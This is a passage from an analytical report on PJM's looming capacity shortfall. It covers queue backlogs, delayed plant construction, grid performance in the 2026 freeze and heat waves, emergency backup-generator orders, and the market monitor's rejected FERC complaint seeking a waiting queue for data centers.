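Gas now accounts for almost half of the output in the queue, compared with at most 5 percent in early 2022. This should help reliability because gas plants have higher ratings. But the studies will take one to two years, and PJM expects to finish this round in 2028, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). At the typical pace of construction, many of the plants would not start running until the early 2030s.

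Developers will also drop many more projects. PJM has processed more than 300 gigawatts of requests since 2020, and about a third of that capacity reached a signed agreement. If the same share of the remaining projects reached one, the round would yield about 56 gigawatts of agreements. The stricter entry rules may raise that share, but it is too early to know.

FERC requires grid operators to complete their studies in 150 days, as Advanced Energy United points out, and PJM still takes longer. PJM is trying out HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project that helps staff check application documents, and plans to evaluate the results during this round.

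### Approved but not built

At the end of September 2026, developers held signed agreements for 49 gigawatts of plants they had not finished, according to PJM Inside Lines. PJM says many of these projects "are either not being built at all" or face obstacles such as state permitting and supply chain backlogs.

Even projects with signed agreements often never get built. PJM counted 103 gigawatts of signed agreements since 2020, and about half of that remains unbuilt. According to Embert's figures, only 17.7 gigawatts of plants entered service between 2022 and May 2026. That leaves roughly 35 gigawatts unaccounted for. A few of those plants may have started running in 2020 or 2021, but developers probably abandoned most of the rest after PJM approved them.

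The 49 gigawatts would also supply much less than their full amount when power is short. In March 2026, developers had 498 unfinished projects with agreements, according to the state figures in PJM's *Interconnection Queue Update* (2026). Of these, 353 were solar farms, 64 were batteries and only 16 were gas plants. If all 49 gigawatts were solar, they would count for about 5 gigawatts of accredited capacity, less than the 6.8-gigawatt shortfall in the July auction. The true value is higher, because batteries and gas plants count for more, but still far below 49 gigawatts.

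### Turbines, permits and money

Gas plant developers now face a long wait for equipment. Advanced Energy United puts the delay for critical components at five to seven years or more. As a clean energy group, it has a reason to stress the problems of gas, but PJM also reports delays, writing in a May 2026 paper that construction timelines for new generation had "more than doubled" (quoted in PA Environment Daily, 2026).

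The developer of a $2 billion gas plant on one of PJM's fast tracks asked to change its plans because of the backlog for gas turbines, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*. PJM objected that the change would be unfair to other developers.

Solar farms and batteries don't need turbines, but they need transformers to connect to high-voltage lines. PJM blames supply chain backlogs for delays to approved projects but doesn't say how much of the delay comes from transformers.

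Most developers are still trying to get state and local permits. In spring 2026, PJM asked developers what they could offer in its planned one-time purchase of new supply. They proposed 397 projects totaling about 136 gigawatts, according to PJM's *RFI Summary* (2026). Of these projects, 58 percent were going through permitting, only 7 percent had all their permits, and another 3 percent were under construction.

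New plants also cost more to build. PJM's May paper put the capital cost of efficient gas plants due in 2026 or 2027 at $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt. For those due between 2028 and 2031, developers routinely reported $2,000 or more. A 1,000-megawatt plant that would have cost up to $1.4 billion now costs at least $2 billion.

A developer has to recover that money over decades, but PJM's auction sets the price of capacity for only one year at a time, and that price is capped. In the same survey, 65 percent wanted a contract of at least ten years, 5 percent would accept one of less than five years, and 13 percent were flexible. PJM's penalties for missing a promised start date also make developers reluctant to commit. NRDC estimates that developers offered only about 0.2 of the 46.5 gigawatts of planned plants eligible for the July 2025 auction.

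Glen Thomas, who heads a trade group for power producers in PJM, argues that his members are ready to build but lack both contracts with data centers and enough transmission lines (Thomas, 2026, *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*). A long contract with a data center would solve much of the financing problem, but it would not make a turbine arrive sooner.

### Old plants and the orders keeping them open

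Supply also shrinks when owners close old plants. In testimony to Congress, Asthana presented data showing that fossil-fuel plants were closing faster than developers were building new ones, according to *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*. In that order, the Department of Energy (DOE) defended its decision to keep one such plant open. Nuclear plants have closed as well. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut its last working reactor in 2019, although its owner announced in 2024 that it would restart the reactor.

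The Department of Energy (DOE) has used its emergency powers to delay some plant closures. Constellation, a power company, had planned to retire two units at its Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania on 31 May 2025. The day before, DOE ordered that they stay available. It has renewed the order about every 90 days, most recently in August with *Order No. 202-26-40* (2026). PJM supported the delay, according to S&P Global's *US DOE orders PJM to keep Constellation plant online*.

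DOE (2026) noted in its May order that each unit can produce 380 megawatts from gas or oil. Together they keep 760 megawatts on the grid, or about 0.4 percent of PJM's generating capacity. During the storm of 26 to 29 January 2026, the units ran for a combined total of more than 124 hours, according to the American Public Power Association. That is about two-thirds of the 192 hours that two units could have run over those four days.

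Energy Central reported in May 2026 that the department had also let PJM keep Unit 4 of Maryland's Wagner plant available. By then the department had issued more than 40 such orders nationwide, and states and advocacy groups were challenging several in court. The orders can preserve useful spare capacity for a few cold days, but they add no new supply. An owner who expects to close a plant within 90 days also has little reason to invest in it.

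### The fast tracks

PJM has also let some new plants skip ahead. Its Reliability Resource Initiative, a one-time offer in early 2025, added projects to the second group of older requests so they would not have to wait for the 2026 round. PJM chose 51 of the 89 eligible projects, totaling 11.8 gigawatts, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026).

Utility Dive reported that gas plants made up 69 percent of the chosen capacity and that 39 of the 51 projects were upgrades to existing plants. PJM expected the projects to provide 9.4 gigawatts of accredited capacity and 90 percent of them to be running by 2030. If they all succeeded, they would more than fill PJM's current shortfall.

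Modo Energy found that 10 of the 51 projects had withdrawn by July 2026. Eight of the 12 new plants were still active, compared with 33 of the 39 upgrades, which are probably easier because the site and much of the equipment already exist. Advanced Energy United says some projects withdrew because there wasn't enough transmission capacity. PJM won't complete the projects' agreements until February 2027, so the initiative has probably added little or nothing to the grid so far.

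FERC approved the newer fast track, the Expedited Interconnection Track, in June 2026. It accepts up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027, and PJM expects to sign an agreement with each developer about ten months after the application. A project must offer at least 250 megawatts of accredited capacity and be able to start within three years. It also needs a commitment from a state authority to help speed up its siting.

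Several parties doubted that this would achieve much. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, told FERC that ten projects a year might be too few. Vistra, a power company, argued that PJM had not explained how the projects would be ready for the next few auctions. FERC answered that it only had to decide whether the plan was reasonable, not whether a better one existed. Shapiro's objection seems weaker than Vistra's, because the track would bring at least 5 gigawatts of accredited capacity if PJM filled all 20 places.

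PJM accepted the first three projects in October, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). Two are batteries in Pennsylvania and Ohio that total 1,660 megawatts, and the third adds 455 megawatts to a gas plant in Pennsylvania. All three are due in mid-2029, too late for the two years in which PJM's auctions have already fallen short.

Advanced Energy United predicted that the entry rules would in effect shut out solar, wind and batteries. It was wrong about batteries but looks right about solar, because at a rating of 10 percent, a solar farm would need 2,500 megawatts of panels to qualify.

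PJM has had less success getting new projects to share connections that existing plants don't fully use. A battery could use a solar farm's connection at night, when it would otherwise sit idle. PJM's process for this has produced little, while two other grid operators, MISO and SPP, are studying about 15 and 14 gigawatts of such projects, mostly batteries, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway*. Observers told him that PJM's rules hinder these projects. New projects can also take over the connection of a plant that is closing, and 18 projects in the second group of older requests are doing so, with about 1.6 gigawatts of connection rights.

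### Who is to blame?

Asthana blamed hostile siting and permitting, and others who side with PJM also blame states for pushing coal and gas plants to close. PJM says delays after it approves a project are outside its control. Advanced Energy United says the backlog in PJM's queue is the main reason clean energy has not arrived as expected.

The unbuilt projects support Asthana in one respect, because they show that PJM's approval is often not enough. They fit less well with the complaint about state climate policy, because most of them are solar farms, which those policies favor. Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana had 38 of the 53 gigawatts with agreements in March 2026, while Maryland, one of the states that the Journal named for closing fossil-fuel plants, had only 1.6. These figures can't show whether state policies have held back gas plants, though, because a developer who expects a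 state to refuse a gas plant may never apply.

PJM's defense also leaves out how recently it approved many of the projects. By spring 2025, its transition process had produced signed agreements for 18 gigawatts of projects with little effect on the grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Chooses 51 Generation Resource Projects To Address Near-Term Electricity Demand Growth*. The group that finished in late 2025 added 14.3 gigawatts. Together they could be up to two-thirds of the 49 gigawatts. Plants typically take five years to go from approval to service, so most of these would still be unfinished even if nothing had gone wrong. They might be running by now if PJM had approved them on time.

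Advanced Energy United cites an analysis by Grid Strategies that found a faster process could have saved customers as much as $7 billion in the 2025/26 auction. The analysis assumed that PJM had connected just 15 percent of the projects in the queue, enough for about 10 gigawatts of accredited capacity. If the queue held 300 gigawatts, as it did in early 2022, 15 percent would be 45 gigawatts, slightly less than what PJM has now approved but developers have not built. Faster studies would therefore have produced these savings only if developers had also built far more of what PJM approved. They might well have done so before costs rose. Developers have withdrawn 174 gigawatts from the queue since 2022, and Advanced Energy United concedes that nobody can know how many of those projects would have survived under a faster process.

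The group also cites a Synapse study, separate from the one for Pennsylvania's regulator, that examined adding wind, solar, batteries, demand response and other measures faster. Synapse found that this would make outages 97 percent less frequent in 2030 than under current trends and save $178 billion. Because 2030 is so close, most of the new plants would have to come from projects that already have agreements or are about to get them. Batteries and demand response could arrive sooner, but much of the rest depends on permits, equipment and financing, which a faster queue would not provide.

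The queue seems to best explain the shortage of new solar farms and batteries in the early 2020s. It explains much less about gas, because few gas developers were in line when PJM closed it. After years of surplus power and low prices, few investors saw a reason to build. The halt then delayed gas developers by up to 21 months after prices jumped in July 2024, which was serious but shorter than the wait for turbines. Cricco's article originally attributed PJM's troubles largely to the queue. FactSet corrected the article in February 2026 because it had counted inactive projects, and the corrected version instead described a long and unpredictable path to operation "despite" the reforms.

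In November 2026, PJM proposed changing the queue again to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A joint study could show which data centers a new plant would be able to serve. But in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), the transmission policy director of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy power, argues that this "mega queue" would delay both the plants and the customers.

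## What happened in the extreme weather of 2026?

PJM got through the January freeze, a heat wave in May and two more in July without ordering a rolling blackout. Each time, the Department of Energy authorized PJM to direct data centers to switch to their backup generators, but PJM never did. It came closest on 2 July, when it was already using every available power plant.

| Episode | Peak PJM forecast (GW) | Actual peak (GW) | Plants out of service (GW) | Highest alert level |
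|---|---|---|---|---|
| January freeze | 148.0 | 140.0 | 24.3 | 1 |
| 18–20 May | 135 | 136.2 | 40.4 (forecast) | 1 |
| 29 June–5 July | 162.9 | 168.2 before demand response | 19.4 | 2 |
| 14–17 July | – | 159.0 | 17.7 | 1 |

NERC defines the alert levels. At level 1, a grid operator has committed all its available supply and is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected needs but still has its minimum reserves. At level 3, it is cutting off customers or is about to.

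### The January freeze

On 22 January, PJM forecast that demand would reach 147.3 gigawatts on the morning of the 27th, above its winter record of 143.9. Winter Storm Fern then brought snow, sleet and ice, followed by days of severe cold. By the 27th, PJM was forecasting that demand would break the record three days in a row, with a peak of 148 gigawatts on the 30th, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026).

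Demand peaked at only 140 gigawatts, on 29 January. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the lower demand to milder weather than forecast (6°F warmer on the 27th) and to closed schools and government offices.

The freeze was more unusual for its length. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis for the market monitor, found that average demand from 24 January to 2 February was 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history. Fuel became a worry, so PJM told the owners of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of running time or less to save them for emergencies. This set aside about 5 gigawatts across 90 units.

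Power plant outages reached 24.3 gigawatts, about half the 46 gigawatts lost in Winter Storm Elliott. Temperatures were nearly as low, although Elliott had a harsher wind chill. Romero Luna found that outages caused by fuel problems fell from about 9.5 gigawatts at the peak of Elliott to 1.6, and credited PJM's newer practice of giving plants early notice to run. Gas output in the Appalachian region fell by about 5 percent, compared with 30 percent in Elliott. Outages caused by equipment failures fell by a smaller proportion than those caused by fuel problems, from 28 gigawatts to 18.

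PJM would probably have avoided blackouts even if demand had reached the forecast peak of 148 gigawatts. It had 180.8 gigawatts of capacity for that winter, and with 24.3 gigawatts out of service, it would have had 156.5 left. Colder weather might have shut down more plants, but PJM could also have recalled exports. On 24 January it sold up to 3 gigawatts of emergency power to MISO, a neighboring grid operator.

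Prices rose steeply, especially near the data centers. In Dominion's zone, the spot price jumped from $200 per megawatt-hour on Saturday morning to $1,800 early on Sunday, according to Energy Central's *Winter Storm Fern is wreaking havoc* (2026). Overloaded lines contributed by keeping cheaper power from reaching Virginia. To relieve them, PJM called on demand response there and around Baltimore and Washington that Sunday. Across PJM, the spot price averaged $290 over the ten days. Customers also owed $805 million in "uplift", which compensates plants that PJM orders to run when market prices don't cover their costs.

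### Storm damage and ordered cuts

At the peak of Winter Storm Fern, about 1.1 million customers were without electricity, mainly in Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, according to EPRINC's *Power Generation During Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Almost all of that area is outside PJM. Outages like these are typical of ice storms, which bring down trees and local power lines, and having more power plants would not prevent such outages.

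PJM itself ordered no power cuts. Reuters' *Forecast record electricity demand to test largest US power grid* (2026) reports that PJM had warned utilities five times that week about possible small cuts because of problems on particular power lines, but had not ordered any by 28 January. PJM's review of the full period to 2 February lists no order to disconnect customers or even to lower voltage.

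### The order on backup generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order whatever generation or delivery of electricity would best meet an emergency. The secretary must first find that the emergency was caused by a sudden rise in demand, or by a shortage of power or of the facilities to supply it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* on the evening of 26 January. The order let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators until the end of the month, but only at level 3 or as a last resort before it.

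The order is weaker evidence of an imminent blackout than it may seem. PJM applied for it after Wright had written to grid operators on 22 January about using backup generators. He wanted them ready to use up to 35 gigawatts nationwide, according to Energy Central. Wright also found that an emergency existed that winter across the continental United States, not just in PJM.

PJM's alerts never went beyond level 1 during the freeze, and its review mentions no use of the backup generators, so they appear not to have helped the grid in January. Grid operators in Florida did use backup generation under federal orders in February, according to the American Public Power Association.

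Backup generators are often diesel engines, and air pollution rules restrict some of them to emergencies. The January order let PJM decide when the generators would run but required owners to monitor and report as far as feasible, and to pay any pollution fees. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and gas pipelines.

PJM asked for more in June. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026), PJM's head of operations, asked the department to let the generators run regardless of federal, state or local environmental limits. Bryson also wanted the order to make clear that utilities could disconnect large customers from the grid to make them switch to the generators. The request covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts.

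The Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* objected that this would increase harmful air pollution. The pollution would matter if PJM used the generators for many hours, but it has to be weighed against the harm of cutting power to homes in extreme heat. In practice, the extra pollution came from power plants. Under separate federal permission, some plants ran beyond their permit limits for a combined 1,035 hours in the January freeze and 1,799 hours in the two July heat waves.

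### The May heat wave

With spring maintenance under way, PJM expected 40.4 of its roughly 182 gigawatts of capacity to be out of service on 18 May. That would leave less than 142 gigawatts to meet forecast demand of about 135 gigawatts. PJM told the Department of Energy that it would have under 5.8 gigawatts of reserves, according to the department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which authorized the use of backup generators from 18 to 20 May.

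Demand reached 136.2 gigawatts on 19 May, the second-highest May peak in more than a decade. Because transmission lines were constrained, PJM called on about 710 megawatts of demand response around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's zone, and another 110 megawatts around Columbus, Ohio.

PJM did not use the backup generators, but according to its review of the heat wave, it would have needed them if it had lost a large power plant or a critical line serving the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. PJM also warned in the review that risk was appearing in the maintenance season as reserves declined.

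### The evening of 2 July

PJM had expected demand to peak at about 156.4 gigawatts in the summer of 2026, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection Prepared To Meet Summer Peak Energy Demands With Adequate Resources* (2026). On 27 June, with a heat wave approaching, it forecast 162.9 gigawatts for 2 July. PJM now estimates that without demand response, demand on 2 July would have reached 168.2 gigawatts, which would break the 2006 record of 165.6. That estimate is also close to 169.1 gigawatts, a peak that PJM considers a one-in-ten chance.

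The record is still an estimate because PJM added the cuts it believed customers had made to the measured peak of 162.7 gigawatts. The companies that manage demand response expected those cuts to total 6.1 gigawatts, but PJM did not yet have meter readings to confirm the total. The record should stand if customers made a little more than half of those cuts.

The next table lists PJM's emergency steps that day, based on PJM's published log (2026) and Baker's *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (2026).

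| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | PJM calls the first demand response customers, who get two hours' notice |
| 5:00 p.m. | PJM declares level 2 and calls emergency demand response |
| 5:18 p.m. | PJM orders maximum generation in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas |
| 5:32 p.m. | PJM warns that large customers there may have to switch to backup generators |
| 5:36 p.m. | PJM orders every plant and all demand response around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's zone to act at once |
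| 5:55 p.m. | Measured demand peaks |
| 8:20 p.m. | PJM lifts the backup generator warning |
| 9:30 p.m. | PJM releases the last demand response customers |

Several plants had failed as demand neared its peak. Dajewski (2026), in *June Hot Weather Operations*, put outages at the peak at 18.4 gigawatts, well above the usual 12.8. PJM had 180.2 gigawatts of generating capacity for the summer, so about 161.8 remained to meet demand of 168.2. The gap of 6.4 gigawatts is close to the estimated 6.1 gigawatts of demand response. This calculation is rough because it leaves out trade with neighboring grids and the drop in solar output toward evening. But it is consistent with S&P Global's report that Dajewski, a senior manager at PJM, told members that PJM had used every available generator.

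The next day, Bresler (2026) wrote in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* that PJM had been close to calling on the backup generators "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen", meaning that something else still had to go wrong. In its reply, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the Department of Energy left out this qualification and said that conditions had nearly compelled PJM to act.

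PJM warned data centers in Dominion's zone again on 3 July but never ordered them to switch to their own generators. Some customers did run their own generators on both days, as part of the emergency demand response they had signed up for. It is not known how much of the demand response came from those generators.

No customers lost power because of a shortage, according to Hanson's (2026) review for ReliabilityFirst, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*. PJM had cut exports, and at times on 3 and 4 July it imported more power than it exported.

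### The part data centers played

Data centers drew about 8.2 gigawatts at the July 2025 peak, and probably more a year later. Without them, PJM might have needed little or no demand response on 2 July. Record heat and an unusual number of plant failures also strained the grid.

The data centers' location made matters worse. PJM took its most urgent steps for the area around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, where transmission lines could not bring in enough power. At a substation on a data center site in Northern Virginia, prices were often more than $500 per megawatt-hour above those in the rest of Dominion's zone, according to Grid Status' *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*. More transmission lines into the area would have helped, as would more power plants.

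Grid Status also found that demand rose by only 1 percent in AEP's zone over the afternoon of 2 July, but by 7 percent in Dominion's. Factories in AEP's zone probably cut back to avoid charges based on their use at peak times. Air conditioning explains the rise in Dominion's zone, where there was no sign of a comparable voluntary cut by data centers.

### The second July heat wave

Demand reached 159 gigawatts on 15 July, and PJM needed no emergency demand response. Outages reached 17.7 gigawatts, nearly as high as two weeks earlier, but demand was about 9 gigawatts lower. Wildfire smoke from Minnesota and Canada helped by keeping temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*), although it also reduced solar output. PJM had enough power to send a steady 6 gigawatts to MISO, which was in an emergency.

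### What the summer says about 2028

In July, PJM met demand that it expects in only about one summer in ten, with more plants out than usual, and it could still have used backup generators and lowered the voltage. That result is encouraging, but only for that year. PJM had bought nearly all the capacity it wanted for that year, but not for the next two.

If the same thing happened in the summer of 2028, with demand 7.5 percent above the expected peak and 10 percent of supply out, PJM would need about 178 gigawatts. With the 14.7 percent reserve it has secured, it would have about 171 gigawatts available, including demand response, and would be 7 gigawatts short. With the 20 percent reserve it wanted, it would have just enough.

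The same method shows PJM about 0.8 gigawatts short on 2 July 2026, so it slightly overstates shortfalls. The gap would also be smaller if developers finished fewer data centers than PJM expects. Backup generators might cover the rest, but PJM has never used them this way and doesn't know how many would start within 15 minutes.

### Entering the winter of 2026–27

PJM went into the winter with about the same margin as a year earlier, because its forecast peak and its capacity had both risen by a little under 2 gigawatts. If outages reached 24.3 gigawatts, as they did in January, PJM would have 7.4 gigawatts to spare after its expected exports.

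A long freeze could still cause trouble. In a 2025 survey, owners reported that about 9 gigawatts of plants could not start reliably at temperatures between 10°F and 20°F, according to Romero Luna. PJM's rules also let owners sell capacity from plants that need 48 hours to start or have only 24 hours of fuel. PJM can run slow-starting plants early, as it did in January, but that is expensive and uses up fuel. Romero Luna proposed requiring plants either to be able to start on a day's notice or to be running already when PJM issues an alert.

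## Should new data centers wait until there is power for them?

Most of the power plants now on the way will arrive too late for the shortfalls of 2027 and 2028. PJM could also narrow the gap by taking on new customers more slowly, as Joseph Bowring, the market monitor, has pressed it to do since October 2025. That month his firm, Monitoring Analytics, warned in its memo *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025) that supply was too small for the large data centers joining the grid and would remain so for the foreseeable future. The firm wanted the data centers to bring their own new power plants. Bowring filed a complaint with FERC in November, which FERC denied in March 2026 without deciding whether PJM may make a data center wait.

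### The monitor's argument

The reasoning in Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* is short:

1. PJM has a duty to serve its customers reliably. Connecting them without the means to supply them does not fulfill it.
2. Reliable service takes wires that can deliver the power and enough capacity to meet the customer's demand, with a reserve on top.
3. PJM lacks the capacity for large new data centers. Its own proposals concede this, because they provide for cutting the data centers' power when supply runs short.
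4. PJM may therefore make large new data centers wait until both the wires and the capacity exist, and it must do so to protect everybody else.

Bowring cited Order No. 2000, the FERC rule that sets out what a regional grid operator must do, as the legal authority. The order gives the operator sole authority to "approve or deny all requests for transmission service" and lets it "review and approve requests for new interconnections". He also cited PJM's own agreements, which make it responsible for planning enough capacity. He argued that no rule authorizes PJM to take on customers it knows it can't serve reliably.

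One difficulty is that data centers apply to their local utilities, not to PJM. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (June 2026) describes the process. PJM studies whether the transmission system can carry the extra power, but its tariff (the rulebook that FERC approves) has no special provisions for large customers. Bowring's queue would add a check on whether there are enough power plants.

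Bowring complained that PJM and its members assumed, without saying so, that they had to connect every data center. But PJM (2025) had told its members in a presentation two months earlier that it had no jurisdiction over connecting customers and could not require them to bring new generation. Bowring had a stronger case for asking FERC to settle the point. He wanted FERC to rule that PJM had this authority, order PJM to write it into the tariff, and find that PJM's failure to clarify and enforce its rules was unjust and unreasonable. He added that PJM needed more explicit rules even if he had misread the current ones.

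### How the queue would work

Monitoring Analytics' *IMM CIFP Large Load Additions (LLA) Proposal* (2025) would have PJM connect a large new data center only when the transmission lines could serve it reliably and there was enough capacity and energy. A developer who wanted to connect sooner could bring new generation that matched the location and duration of the data center's demand. PJM would count only the accredited capacity of that generation, and the developer would also have to cover a share of the reserve. The generation would have to be new because a data center that bought the output of an existing plant would leave less for everyone else.

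By PJM's figures for 2028/29, each 1,000 megawatts of peak demand requires about 940 megawatts of accredited capacity, including the reserve. To supply that, a developer would need about 1,190 megawatts of gas turbines at PJM's reference rating of 79 percent, or 9,400 megawatts of solar panels at a rating of 10 percent, which would still produce nothing at night.

The same figures suggest that roughly 7.3 gigawatts of new data center demand would have to wait. The capacity PJM has secured for 2028/29 can support a peak of about 158.7 gigawatts at its planning standard. PJM expected a peak of 156 gigawatts in 2026 and expects 166 in 2028, so it would have room for less than 3 of the 10 gigawatts of growth.

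The wait might last about two years. PJM expects the plants it chose for its first fast track to supply 9.4 gigawatts of accredited capacity, most of it by 2030, which would be enough for those 7.3 gigawatts. The wait would be longer if more of these projects withdrew or older plants closed, and other data centers would join the queue in the meantime. It could also be much shorter if utilities' lower demand forecasts from September 2026 prove accurate, because most of the 2028 shortage and most of the queue may then disappear.

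A data center that brings its own new gas plant may not get power much faster than one that waits, because gas turbines are backlogged. Studying new plants faster would help a little. In January 2026, FERC let SPP, the grid operator to the west, create a separate study process for plants that serve only a large customer no more than two substations away. Such a plant sends no power across the wider grid, so SPP can limit the study to local effects. In June, FERC suggested that PJM consider something similar.

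A queue could also fill with speculative requests, as PJM's queue for power plants did, because a place in line would be valuable. FERC's June order suggests ways to limit such requests from large customers, including a nonrefundable fee, financial commitments that rise as the study of a request advances, and a requirement to disclose duplicate requests.

### PJM's reply

PJM answered the complaint on 15 December 2025, mostly with objections to its form and timing. It said Bowring had not identified any law, regulation or rule that PJM had broken, and was speculating about what its board might do with the 12 proposals then before it, one of which was his own. PJM considered the filing a request for a declaratory order, a ruling that removes uncertainty about the law, and said it didn't meet the requirements for one.

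PJM also pointed to a national rulemaking on large customers that the Department of Energy had asked FERC to begin. One of the basic questions in that rulemaking was the boundary between federal and state authority, and PJM argued that FERC should not settle it for one region first.

These were good reasons to dismiss the complaint, but they had little bearing on whether a queue was a good idea. PJM did not argue that one would be unlawful or harmful. The point about timing also became weaker a month later, on 16 January 2026, when the board chose a package without a queue. Under that package, some new large customers without their own supply would face early power cuts.

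The Data Center Coalition and the PJM Power Providers Group, a trade group for plant owners, jointly asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). Constellation, Talen, the utility FirstEnergy and the Electric Power Supply Association filed protests. Opponents argued that Bowring had not shown PJM to be failing its reliability standards. The complaint itself put the current shortage at only about 200 megawatts, which supported their argument. The auction the following month left PJM more than 6 gigawatts short for 2027/28.

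Both industries have a commercial interest in the outcome, since data center companies want to connect quickly and power plant owners earn more when capacity is scarce. That doesn't make their legal argument wrong, and FERC largely agreed with it.

### Who has authority over new customers?

The most substantial objection came from the Organization of PJM States (OPSI), which represents the state utility commissions. OPSI argued in its *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer*, dated 18 December, that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states. State law also obliges utilities to serve customers. If PJM could override a state's decision to connect a factory or data center, it would take over part of the state's job. OPSI expected a single queue for 14 jurisdictions with different policies to cause conflict among the states and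 between the states and FERC.

OPSI's staff had warned in the *Commission Staff Position Statement on CIFP* (2025) that voluntary programs alone would not keep supply adequate. OPSI wanted strong incentives for the suppliers of new large customers to bring generation, storage or demand response, and wanted utilities to cut those customers' power before anyone else's.

Nine state commissions supported OPSI's answer, while those of Illinois, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia abstained. The four zones where PJM expects the most data center growth lie largely in those five states and account for about four-fifths of the growth it expects by 2030. New Jersey's commission supported the answer but also told FERC that state oversight would not be enough, because the costs and reliability effects cross state lines.

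Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Illinois, Maryland, Delaware and Ohio made the best case for PJM's authority to refuse connections. Joint Consumer Advocates (2026) argued that the power to approve a connection must include the power to refuse it, since otherwise PJM's approval is "a mere rubber stamp". PJM would be refusing the utility's request to draw more from the regional grid, not regulating the data center. They cited a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that federal regulation of the wholesale market can lawfully affect retail sales, even substantially.

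Their practical argument is stronger. In many PJM states, the utility that connects a data center has no responsibility for generating its power. A state can judge the project's effect on its own network but is poorly placed to judge the effect on PJM's 13 other jurisdictions. If PJM can't refuse to connect a data center either, nobody is responsible for checking whether the region has enough power plants for the next customer. That is a good reason to give somebody that authority, though it doesn't prove that Congress gave it to PJM.

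### Discrimination and delay

Federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers, and a queue for data centers alone would probably be challenged on that ground. A steel mill could connect at once while a data center of the same size had to wait, even if both added the same amount to peak demand. Bowring would answer that data centers are causing the shortage. But the last few gigawatts of demand cause a shortage only when added to existing demand, and data centers that already have power would keep it without bringing any power plants of their own.

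FERC has accepted special rules for large customers in SPP. The rules require extra studies and equipment for any new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 megawatts on a high-voltage line, and for smaller ones at lower voltages. A PJM queue based on size would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the customer's business. But OPSI pointed out that the complaint didn't define "large" and warned that a threshold as low as 5 megawatts would conflict with terms that states had already approved for industrial customers.

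Delay is the industry's main practical concern. In the national rulemaking, the Data Center Coalition and Google were among those who told FERC that connecting large customers efficiently mattered for national security and economic development. If a data center took two years to build and its power took five to arrive, the building would stand idle for three years. Few developers would accept that, and many would build in another region or not at all.

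A queue for data centers could also discourage investors from building the power plants that would shorten it. If PJM removed waiting data centers from its forecast, capacity prices would fall and new plants would earn less. Governor Shapiro told FERC he agreed that PJM had no way to moderate growth, but he opposed "rationing" connections. He preferred faster approval of new plants and incentives for data centers to accept power cuts.

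Bowring's fast route partly addresses this objection because developers would need a contract with someone willing to build a plant to leave the queue. Plant owners might therefore get some of the contracts they say they lack, even as the queue lowered the prices their existing plants earn.

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club also opposed the complaint, although they agreed that data centers threatened reliability and affordability. They found the request too vague and feared it would intrude on state authority and make it harder for PJM to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills.

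### Why FERC said no

FERC unanimously denied the complaint on 23 March 2026, according to *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, a summary from New York's grid reliability council (NYSRC). Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, Bowring had to prove that PJM's existing rules were unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, or that PJM was violating its tariff or another legal requirement, so showing that a queue would be better was not enough.

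The case failed on the question of PJM's duty to serve reliably. FERC found that NERC's standards require PJM to determine how much capacity it needs and to identify any shortfall, but not to fix it, RTO Insider reported. PJM can therefore connect a data center, report that it is short of capacity and still comply. The consumer advocates were right that turning a customer away would not force anyone to build a power plant, but this doesn't show that PJM has a duty to turn anyone away.

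FERC called the complaint "procedurally inadequate" and said that finding was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" the complaint raised. FERC was already considering those issues in other cases and expected further proposals from PJM.

The ruling found that Bowring had not proved PJM must make data centers wait, but whether PJM may do so is still undecided. PJM could propose a queue itself under section 205 of the same law, and would have to show only that its plan was reasonable. FERC would then have to decide how far its authority extends.

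Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first request a rehearing within 30 days, which in this case meant by 22 April. PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026) records the denial and lists no rehearing request, but it covers events only up to 9 April. There is no public sign of a later request or an appeal.

### What FERC did next

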